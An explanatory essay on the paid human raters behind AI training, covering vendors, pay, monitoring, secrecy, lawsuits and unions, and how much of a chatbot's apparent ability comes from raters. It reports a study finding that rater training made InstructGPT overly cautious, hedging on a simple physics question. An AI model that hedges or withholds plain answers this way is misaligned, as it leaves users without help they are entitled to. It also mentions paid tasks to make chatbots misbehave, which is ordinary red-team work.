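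A supplier may depend heavily on a client that has 15 suppliers and can do without any one of them. Google provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and Appen then cut at least 100 jobs. Nobody outside the company knows how many of its contractors lost work. In June 2025, Google decided to leave Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of it. Google reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's income, and a month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities.

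Vendors in this position have good reason to accept lower prices and tighter deadlines and pass both on to raters. A Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a meeting with the man in charge of rating projects for Google. "You better get your times down or you won't have a job," he said, because they had not yet secured the project.

### From cents to hundreds of dollars

The best-known pay figure comes from Kenya. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had used workers there to make ChatGPT less toxic. The vendor, Sama (formerly Samasource), paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build a tool that tags problematic content.

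According to TIME, these workers labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train software to detect them. They weren't rating ChatGPT's answers, so the figure, though part of ChatGPT's history, isn't a pay rate for comparing answers. It is also several years old.

More recent figures vary enormously:

| Work | Pay | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text in Kenya for OpenAI | $1.32–2 an hour | January 2023 |
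| Labelling data for five platforms from Colombia | 5–25 cents a task | October 2025 |
| Data work in the United States (survey median) | $15 an hour | September 2025 |
| Outlier's listings for biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | $30–50 an hour | October 2025 |
| Specialist work on Mercor and similar platforms | Up to $150 an hour, sometimes more | October 2026 |
| Listings for civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 an hour | October 2026 |

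The Colombian and Outlier figures come from an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). The two highest figures come from Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*.

Pay per task is hard to compare with pay per hour. At 15 cents a task, a worker who takes one minute per task earns $9 an hour, and one who takes ten minutes earns 90 cents. AFP reported that Scale AI's Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale replied that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both claims can be true of the same tasks only if Scale assumes the tasks take far less time than workers say.

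Advertised hourly rates can also mislead, because they don't show how many hours of work a person will get. A lawyer who gets two hours' work in a month at $400 an hour earns $800, while someone who works 29 hours a week at $15 an hour earns nearly $1,900 a month. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, though some presumably work full days and others an hour or two.

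### The survey of American data workers

The $15 median comes from the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published on 30 September. Between April and July, the researchers tested a questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 respondents for about an hour each.

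People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and people who have left the work are less likely to see it. The respondents also had many different jobs. Some rated chatbots' answers, while others rated search results or moderated content. They named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The report has some inconsistencies, for example giving the share of independent contractors as both 19 and 23 per cent. Its figures show that certain conditions exist at well-known vendors, but not how common those conditions are among all American raters.

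| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The contractors' higher rate is worth less than it seems because they have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. They were also more likely to report unpaid training (56 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of employees). Of all respondents, only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, 25 per cent relied on public assistance, and more than half had at least one other job.

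Much of the time that respondents spent at their computers was unpaid. Two thirds waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and 26 per cent waited more than eight. Only 30 per cent said that they earned anything while no tasks were available. A worker's real hourly pay is therefore:

effective pay = hourly rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 comes to $435:

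| Unpaid hours a week | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | $15.00 |
| 3 | $13.59 |
| 8 | $11.76 |

This is an illustration, since the person with the median wage may not work the median hours. But it shows how a legal wage can fall below the minimum once unpaid hours are counted. Kirn Gill II, who rated search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum was $13.75. Eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones would have reduced his average to $10.97. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their own effective pay, 73 per cent believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

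Training and tests, like waiting, lower workers' average hourly pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. John, a worker in Brighton, started at $15 an hour, slightly above the British minimum wage. In three months he spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

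Some workers lose all their pay for a task. Several Outlier workers described tasks that paid a reduced rate once a time limit had passed, then nothing if they still hadn't finished after a further period. One former worker described to AWU-CWA and TechEquity a task that allowed two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and paid nothing if it didn't. Such a rule shifts risk from the lab to the rater, because a safer chatbot makes the task harder. It also gives the rater a strong reason to submit a doubtful example of misbehaviour as time runs out.

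Suspensions can stop a worker's income without warning. Vendors had suspended 31 per cent of respondents at some time, and 88 per cent of those received no pay while suspended. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of the rules, until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that automated software had flagged the breach and that nobody had looked at the case.

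### Timers and sudden pauses at Mercor

Higher rates don't remove these problems. Dzieza interviewed people who produce training data and reports similar problems among the professionals who write rubrics and golden answers for Mercor. This account follows a Chinese version of the feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

Katya, the writer whose rubric work Dzieza described, opened an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but closed the page when it asked her to do a video interview with an AI. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor, did the interview and got an offer. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She enjoyed the first project and began saving for a deposit on a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she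 started and cancelled it a few days later.

On her next project, managers would announce on Slack that new tasks were coming in half an hour. Everyone raced to claim them while a progress bar showed how few remained. Katya began to leave meals when she heard a notification. A third project resembled the first, but she also had to write prompts the model failed on, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and lower pay. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and recruited others.

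A program called Insightful records Mercor contractors' time to the second and monitors what they do on their computers. If someone stops typing for a few minutes, it prompts them to say whether they have been working. Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. This seems a poor way to measure a job that is largely reading and thinking, since a lawyer who spends ten minutes considering a criterion types nothing in that time.

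Chris, a television writer, noticed that colleagues who mentioned going over the time limit had sometimes disappeared from Slack by the next day. He started turning Insightful off while he read his instructions to look faster. When he ran out of time, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay.

Working off the clock can greatly reduce a worker's effective pay. A retail specialist saw the allowance for each of her tasks fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If a task takes five hours and pays $45 an hour, a worker who is allowed three and a half hours and finishes it off the clock receives $157.50, or $31.50 for each hour worked. If the rate also drops by $8, as Katya's did, effective pay falls to $25.90 an hour. That is a 42 per cent cut, although the advertised rate has fallen by only 18 per cent.

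Hidden work also makes the vendor's records inaccurate. If enough people turn off the timer, the logs will show that the task takes three and a half hours, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the limit is fair or even generous. The retail specialist coped by turning Insightful off and asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write prompts that would defeat them. She then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.

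The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, which they consider cheating. This is a serious concern, because clients pay for human expertise and lose most of what they paid for if a chatbot supplies it. However, the retail specialist's experience suggests that monitoring combined with short time limits can encourage workers to use AI. A vendor could test this by giving some workers more time and comparing how much AI-written material each group submits.

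### Google's raters

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in 2023, Google raters who assessed search results won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. Silva puts the new rate at $14.50 and describes the raters as Appen workers, some of whom also trained the model now called Gemini. A year later, Google ended the Appen contract, telling the Guardian that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to other suppliers. A client can easily make such a raise worthless by changing vendors, though the timing doesn't show that Google ended the contract because of the raise.

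Raters at GlobalLogic have campaigned for standard pay, fair rises, paid time off for everyone and more secure jobs. GlobalLogic's direct employees get benefits that raters hired through its staffing firms do not. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic raters working on Gemini and Google's AI search features lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. The union alleges retaliation. This is plausible but hard to establish from outside, because vendors also cut jobs when a client needs less work, and those cuts may include people who complained.

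When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied employing them and said that the vendors do. This often describes the contracts correctly, since the vendors hire the raters and pay their wages. But a client that decides the volume of work and negotiates its price still influences much of what happens to raters.

Time pressure at GlobalLogic has also affected how raters check answers. Andrew Lauzon, a rater there and a union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour researching it themselves. A rater who does this may approve one of Gemini's mistakes because Gemini makes the same mistake when asked.

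### Replies from the companies

Fairwork, a project at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has assessed four of the 30 suppliers on Silva's list, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Only two of them guaranteed the minimum wage. Appen replied that it has since introduced rates that pay everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective" and said it had invested in improving its workers' conditions. Amazon referred to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to treat workers with dignity and respect.

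Scale's main argument is that contributors choose when and how much they work. Outlier's terms neither guarantee them work nor require them to do any. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed shift for someone who can go a week without the income. The freedom to refuse a task is less useful to someone who needs the money that week, particularly if other people will claim the task within minutes.

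### Why people take the work

Many raters like parts of the job, and some like it a lot. Respondents to the American survey, about a third of whom reported a disability, valued working from home at hours they chose, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. One GlobalLogic contractor had switched to online work after catching Covid three times at a campus job. Katya said her first Mercor project felt like having a real job. Chris had no other income, and Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, found the work depressing but needed the money.

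UCLA Anderson Review's *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret* summarises a larger study that offers some evidence on how satisfaction varies, a 2024 survey of 934 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They were split roughly evenly between the United States, India and the rest of the world, and about 60 per cent used the work to supplement other income. The sample was not representative, because the researchers wanted people who were active on several platforms. Most tasks on such platforms are also simpler than rating a chatbot's answers.

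One in five respondents called Mechanical Turk somewhat or very unfair. Those who found their tasks boring were six times as likely to say so as those who found them engaging. People who spent more than 30 per cent of their time on unpaid searches for work also considered the platform less fair.

Full-time workers spent more time searching than part-timers, took fewer breaks and felt more obliged to accept tasks, yet they rated the platform as fairer. The researchers suggest that full-timers may have had worse alternatives, or none. People who disliked the work may also have stopped doing it full time, which would leave a more contented group. Either way, a high satisfaction score doesn't prove that conditions are good, and workers who depend most on a platform may be less likely than others to complain about it.

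The study also suggests that vendors can choose how fairly they treat workers. A group of 165 respondents who had also worked on Prolific rated it as significantly fairer than any other platform. Prolific requires clients to pay at least $8 an hour, limits the number of workers to match the tasks available, and directs more tasks to people who have completed fewer. Eight dollars is a low minimum by American standards, but it is worth more when workers spend less unpaid time looking for tasks. On Prolific, someone who spent one hour in ten looking would average $7.20 an hour at the minimum rate. On a platform where they spent four hours in ten looking, they would need a rate of $12 an hour to average the same. The researchers add that Prolific seems to produce better data.

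### What raters may not know or say

Raters often don't know which company they are working for. Mercor's managers refer to "the client" and give projects code names. Outlier has used names such as Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun, and one of its workers said it strictly forbids them even to discuss their suspicions about the client. At Mercor, people who work out the client's identity are not allowed to tell their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets contractors describe their work only in general terms, as providing expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some contractors are so afraid of breaking the rules that they replace the code names with others when they talk online, calling a project named Raven "Poe".

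A Digitive worker complained that non-disclosure agreements make it hard to write a convincing CV, because applicants can't describe what they have done. Secrecy also makes it hard for raters to compare pay across projects or find out how much the client paid for their work. Some would like to know what their work is for. One worker who had labelled satellite images wondered how they would be used, and might have turned the job down if they were for military use.

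The public learns little more. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which companies they used to annotate data for their models. Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT gave the number of raters, and the nationalities, ages and education of those who answered a survey. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card, by comparison, refers to Anthropic's suppliers collectively as "data work platforms". Such limited detail was already normal when Kirk and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023.

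Users may not know that raters exist. In Project Lily, where contractors judge ChatGPT's replies to real conversations, some prompts ask ChatGPT to keep their contents private. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats. OpenAI runs conversations through software called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove personal information before anyone reads them, but it acknowledges that the software can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. Even if the filter removes every name, a neighbour might still recognise a user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job.

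Contractors have instructions to report any personal information they find, but by then they have read it. ChatGPT's settings let users decide whether OpenAI may use their chats to improve its models. A user who leaves this setting on has given permission in some sense, but may not expect a person to read about, for example, their divorce. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. OpenAI has publicly announced that it separately reviews some chats for safety, such as those in which a user appears to be planning to hurt someone.

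### What the secrecy protects

Labs have a strong commercial reason for secrecy, because competitors could learn what a lab wants its model to do from its rubrics, and what the model can't yet do from the prompts that defeat it. The reaction to Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI shows that labs take this risk seriously. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), the purchase raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' AI development. Google reportedly left Scale AI for this reason.

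Security is a second reason for secrecy. Vendors hold labs' unreleased material, users' conversations and their own workers' personal details. Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026, according to court documents described by HR Dive, and SC Media reports that Meta paused its work with the company as a result. Contractors also had a lot to lose, because Mercor interviews applicants on camera and checks their backgrounds. Confidentiality agreements discourage workers from leaking information but don't stop outsiders from breaking into a vendor's systems.

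Platforms also keep some rules secret to prevent manipulation. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said platforms justify not explaining suspensions by saying they need to stop scammers. Similar reasoning applies to hidden test items, which would be useless if raters could recognise them. A rater who knew the client might also favour its chatbot, or choose badly on purpose because they disliked the company.

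These are good reasons to conceal prompts, rubrics, test items and, in some cases, the client's name, but not to withhold how many raters a lab uses, which countries they live in, what they earn and whether they get paid for training. A competitor would learn very little from this information. Naming vendors is a harder case, because it might help an attacker choose a target, though many vendors already advertise their best-known clients. Amazon says it screens the cybersecurity of the data vendors it recommends to customers and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon checks the vendors' working conditions.

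### Lawsuits, new rules and unions

Most of the American lawsuits concern whether raters are independent contractors or employees. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A vendor can argue that raters choose their own hours, but raters can reply that the vendor times their work, monitors their screens and sells the result as its main product.

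Former workers filed three cases against Scale AI in California between October 2024 and January 2025. One accused it, along with Outlier and the recruitment firm HireArt, of dismissing more than 500 people without the required 60 days' notice. In another, Steve McKinney alleged that the company promised $25 an hour but paid only part of that. The third concerned overtime and rest periods. Scale was still declining to comment on ongoing cases in October 2025.

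The largest claim against Mercor comes from a more recent suit, filed in Texas on 8 May, which accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. Mercor has also faced at least seven class actions since its data breach, over privacy rather than wages, according to Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. These are all allegations, and any of the cases could be settled without a ruling on whether raters are employees.

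In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued both Sama and Meta over their working conditions. Sama lost its contract with Meta in 2026 and announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi (Capital FM, 2026, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*). In November it told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Workers who win a claim against a company in liquidation may collect little, so it matters a great deal to them whether a court also holds the company's client responsible.

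The European Union has tried to settle employment status through its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, which gave member states until 2 December 2026 to change their national laws. When the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, those laws must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also tell workers about automated monitoring, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The rules cover online work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so they could help Outlier's workers in Portugal and Germany, but not John in Brighton. Courts will have to decide whether a platform controls a rater who may refuse any task but works under a timer.

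The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for employment, has been developing a binding standard for platform work. In June 2025 its members agreed that the standard should be a convention and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after two countries ratify them, and bind only the countries that ratify. Even on the fastest timetable, raters could not rely on this one in December 2026.

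Unions have won some improvements without new laws. In 2024, workers at Accenture who write help pages for Google negotiated a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. GlobalLogic's raters were still campaigning for similar security when AWU-CWA and TechEquity published their survey. Workers at Covalen, which does AI training and other work for Meta in Dublin, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay. In Nairobi, the Data Labelers Association had about 800 members by October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the platforms. Organising is harder for people who work alone at home for an unnamed client, and a confidentiality agreement may leave them unsure what they can safely tell each other.

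## How much of a model's apparent intelligence comes from raters

People who say that hidden workers make AI look intelligent can mean different things. Some mean that a person secretly does the work while the customer waits, as Ayesha did when she compared two photographs for Uber. Others mean that people taught the model how to respond, such as by answering the question and sounding confident. The strongest claim is that people supplied the model's knowledge and ability to reason.

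Any of these can be true without the others, but people often confuse them. For example, someone who learns that contractors read ChatGPT conversations may conclude that they also write the replies, and someone who learns that raters taught ChatGPT to be polite may conclude that they also taught it subjects such as chemistry.

### Preparing, verifying and impersonating AI

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) sorts this labour by when people step in. It draws on 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform and on interviews with workers, clients and platform owners.

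"Preparation" means making or labelling data before a system learns from it. Some French workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. "Verification" means checking the output of a system that is already in use. A transcriber called J. listened to clips of 3 to 15 seconds, compared them with a virtual assistant's transcripts, and corrected the mistakes. "Impersonation" means doing a job that the customer believes software is doing.

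RLHF work belongs partly to preparation and partly to verification:

| Task | Role |
|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration or a golden answer | Preparation |
| Comparing a model's answers before its release | Preparation, although a model wrote the material |
| Rating a released chatbot's answers, as in Project Lily | Verification, which also prepares data for the next version |
| Writing the reply while the user waits | Impersonation, which is not part of RLHF |

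Tubaro and colleagues expected such overlaps because developers use corrections like J.'s to retrain the system. Impersonation is easier to distinguish, because in Project Lily the user receives ChatGPT's reply before a rater reads it.

### The hidden-labour thesis

In the 2017 Harvard Business Review article *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, Gray and Suri compared AI to the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be a man pulling levers behind a curtain. Taken literally, the comparison implies that humans are posing as AI.

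In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri describe the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is the gap between what software and people can do. Workers help narrow this gap by training the software, but people then find new uses for the software, and it fails in new ways. Social networks, for example, created a need for content moderation on an unprecedented scale. Companies can therefore need as many workers as before, but for different tasks, even when their software improves.

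Lilly Irani, who studies Amazon's Mechanical Turk, argues that few people notice the workers because code and spreadsheets hide them. A programmer can send a task to a person in much the same way as to a computer. In *The Cultural Work of Microwork*, she argues that this also lets employers think of themselves as innovators instead of managers of "global data factories".

The writer and film-maker Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" for work that seems automated but is in large part done by people. In *The Automation Charade*, Taylor argues that this harms the workers, whose labour we fail to value, and misleads us into believing that machines are "smarter than they really are".

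Antonio Casilli, one of the three researchers behind the French study, defines labour much more broadly. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) includes the unpaid contributions of ordinary users, such as the content they create, whether or not they regard this as work. By that definition, anyone whose forum posts ended up in a training dataset helped to produce the chatbot. James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant take a similarly broad view in *Feeding the Machine* (2024), describing AI as an "extraction machine" that consumes natural resources, labour and humanity's collective knowledge.

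People write the text, label it, judge the results and correct the mistakes, while companies hide much of this work, partly through secrecy agreements. Users see only the software, so they credit it with abilities that came from people. These arguments hold even if no one is secretly answering in the chatbot's place.

Tubaro and colleagues add that the correction never ends. A system needs new data as the world changes, and somebody has to check whether it still works when new customers use it in new ways. The researchers therefore call the need for human labour structural and reject the idea that it will disappear once the technology matures. Their forecast assumes that AI will continue to rely on statistical learning and that investors will continue to pay for it.

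The forecast has held up well. Chatbots have improved greatly since 2020, and labs are spending more on human experts. However, labs now also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, sometimes without any human judgement of the answers. Tubaro and colleagues had assumed it would be useful only in narrow areas such as games, where a simulation can supply the data. They also argued that companies would keep using people wherever people were cheaper than machines. For simple comparisons, machines are now cheaper.

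### Whether a person writes the answers

People do sometimes impersonate AI systems. The founders of Julie Desk, a French company that sold an automated assistant for arranging meetings, spent eight months answering every request by hand before writing the software. The software they then wrote got only about 80 per cent of replies right, and employees corrected the rest and approved every message before it went out. As of May 2019, people also placed as many as a quarter of the calls for Google Duplex, which books restaurant tables by telephone.

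Some companies had little or no AI. A student told Tubaro and colleagues about an internship at a company that advertised automated recommendations for luxury travel but sent all the work to people in Madagascar. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed over 2,800 European companies that called themselves AI start-ups, and found evidence of AI in about 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent may have been selling ordinary software as AI rather than using people to imitate it.

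Large chatbots, by contrast, give too many answers too quickly for people to be writing them. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day and each took a person five minutes to write, the work would require over 10 million people on eight-hour shifts. A person typing 30 words a minute would also need nearly 17 minutes for a 500-word answer, which a chatbot can produce in seconds.

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open model such as Llama, disconnect from the internet and still get answers. This proves that a language model can answer without a person writing the replies, though a company could still secretly pass a few difficult requests to staff in its own product.

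The same test shows a limit of the argument about endless correction. A copy of Llama downloaded in 2024 works as well today as it did then, although no rater has corrected it since. It has no information about later events, and nobody has adapted it to new uses. Julie Desk, by contrast, would immediately have got one reply in five wrong without its staff. Developers need continuing human judgement to improve a chatbot and keep it suited to its users, but a trained chatbot can answer questions without it.

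A person secretly does the work in some products sold as AI, but not in the ordinary operation of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### What raters changed in GPT-3

The best evidence that raters make a great difference comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. The smallest version had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. On customers' requests, raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In this test, some training on human judgements improved the answers more, in the raters' view, than making the model 135 times larger.

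For the largest InstructGPT, the imitation and reinforcement learning stages together took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. The results also depended on the choice of example instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained other copies of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Against the same baseline, InstructGPT won 73 per cent of comparisons, while the models trained on the public collections won less than 30 per cent.

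These were measures of preference, however, not knowledge. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story, and only about one in eight was an open question. A small model that follows the prompt can easily beat a large one that does not, even if the large one contains far more knowledge.

Better prompting closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. At 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when the researchers began GPT-3's prompt with examples of what they wanted. GPT-3 improved without further training, so it already had some of the ability, and the examples prompted it to use that ability more often.

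InstructGPT's behaviour in French and in computer code, which made up a tiny share of the raters' material, suggests the same. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, also in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a program was for, GPT-3 sometimes replied with four multiple-choice options and answered the question only about half the time. InstructGPT answered more reliably. Raters had taught the model, mostly in English, to do as it was asked, and it applied this to the French and programming it had learned from GPT-3's original training text.

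Raters may also have made InstructGPT too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 said that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT said that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed several possibilities, including the obvious one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this caution arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

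By a rough calculation, the rankings could have carried at most about 77 kilobytes of information, even if raters had ranked nine answers for all 33,207 training prompts. A 70,000-word novel takes up roughly 400 kilobytes. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways without ties, so one such ranking contains at most about 18.5 bits of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Demonstrations can carry more than rankings because they contain sentences, but InstructGPT's were mostly short.

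### A thousand examples and a borrowed style

If raters mainly teach a model a style of answering, it shouldn't need much of their work. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Meta and several universities, tested this in *LIMA* by training the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training text, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users.

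Crowdworkers then compared the new model, also called LIMA, with leading chatbots of the time on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The table counts ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4 still won outright more than half the time. But the result is remarkable for so few examples, especially as LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written ones. In a separate check of 50 answers, the researchers judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

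LIMA still relied on human labour, but took it from elsewhere. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves, which they found laborious, and took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. From Stack Exchange, where unpaid volunteers write answers and vote on them, they used only top answers with a score of at least 10. When they trained a smaller model on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, it scored half a point lower on a six-point scale than the same model trained on filtered ones.

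LIMA's results also depended on crowdworkers' opinions, and a second experiment from the same month showed how much an answer's style can influence those opinions. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to copy ChatGPT, using conversations that people had posted online. The style they copied was one that ChatGPT had learned partly from raters. About 70 crowdworkers compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's and rated around 70 per cent of the small models' answers as equal or better.

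On automatic tests, however, the copies were no better than their base models at factual questions, programming or problem-solving, and on some tests they got worse with more training. When asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, the best copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Using a larger base model improved the results far more than training on more conversations.

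These convincing but wrong answers show the difference between style and knowledge unusually clearly. The copies had learned enough of ChatGPT's style to seem nearly as intelligent to people who didn't check their answers, but they knew no more than before. Anyone who judges a chatbot's intelligence by talking to it is therefore judging, to a considerable extent, what raters taught it.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is too strong, though, if it means that later training can improve only style. Gudibande and colleagues also trained a model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, and its accuracy on similar test questions rose sharply, nearly to ChatGPT's level. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two copies of a small Llama model, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples from a single task, either school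 mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The copy trained on the task did far better at it.

A thousand worked problems can't contain the answers to the test, so the model presumably learned how to use abilities it already had, for example by setting out a calculation in steps. This is more than politeness or layout, but much less than learning arithmetic from nothing. The claim that people taught the model its manner is well supported if "manner" includes working habits as well as tone.

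### Reasoning without raters

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek provided the clearest test of whether raters are responsible for the step-by-step reasoning that newer models do before they answer. It trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model, using no demonstrations or ratings. The model attempted problems in mathematics and programming, and simple rules rewarded it for a correct final answer and for setting out its work in the required format. Code counted as correct if it passed its tests.

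R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its own steps, although nobody had shown it how or judged whether each step was sensible.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to solve problems without raters, but its output switched between languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, which human annotators had helped to tidy, and later added training on human preferences. It used this human work largely to make the reasoning presentable.

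Raters may have had some indirect influence on R1-Zero. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in the base model's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which had been through RLHF. The base model also contributed a great deal. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models, given enough attempts at each problem, could solve at least as many problems as versions trained with verifiable rewards. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training can make that occasional success reliable, which looks like a new ability when the model gets only one attempt at each problem.

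A rater could, in principle, have written out solutions to R1-Zero's contest problems, but nobody could have written out a result that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its system AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best previous method of its kind, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49.

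The saving is small, but no rater could have supplied the method or relied on memory to prefer it to another, because no one knew it existed. Such discoveries have since become much more common, and by 2026 they included proofs that solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

### What experts and problem-writers contribute

People wrote R1-Zero's problems and their answers, as well as AlphaEvolve's scoring programs, and defenders of the hidden-labour thesis can point to this work. It matters because a model trained only on easy problems would have learned little, and a faulty scoring program would have rewarded nonsense. But people can set a problem without knowing how to solve it, as when they look for a faster way to multiply grids of numbers.

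A stronger reply is that labs now pay for knowledge as well as opinions about tone. Doctors, lawyers and scientists write rubrics and golden answers that contain what they know. For example, a physician who writes that an answer must give a certain dose is supplying a medical fact.

How much of that knowledge reaches the model depends on the method. If the model imitates a golden answer, it trains on the fact directly. In reinforcement learning, a grader uses the rubric to score the model's answers, but the model has no access to the rubric, so the rubric can only reinforce things that the model already writes some of the time. If a model gives the right dose in one answer out of 100 and writes 16 answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 per cent. If it gives the right dose only once in 10,000 answers, the chance is about 0.2 per cent, and the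 grader will almost never have a correct answer to reward.

A rubric therefore works better for teaching a model which parts of its existing knowledge matter than for adding new facts. That can still help a good deal, as physicians' rubrics did in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

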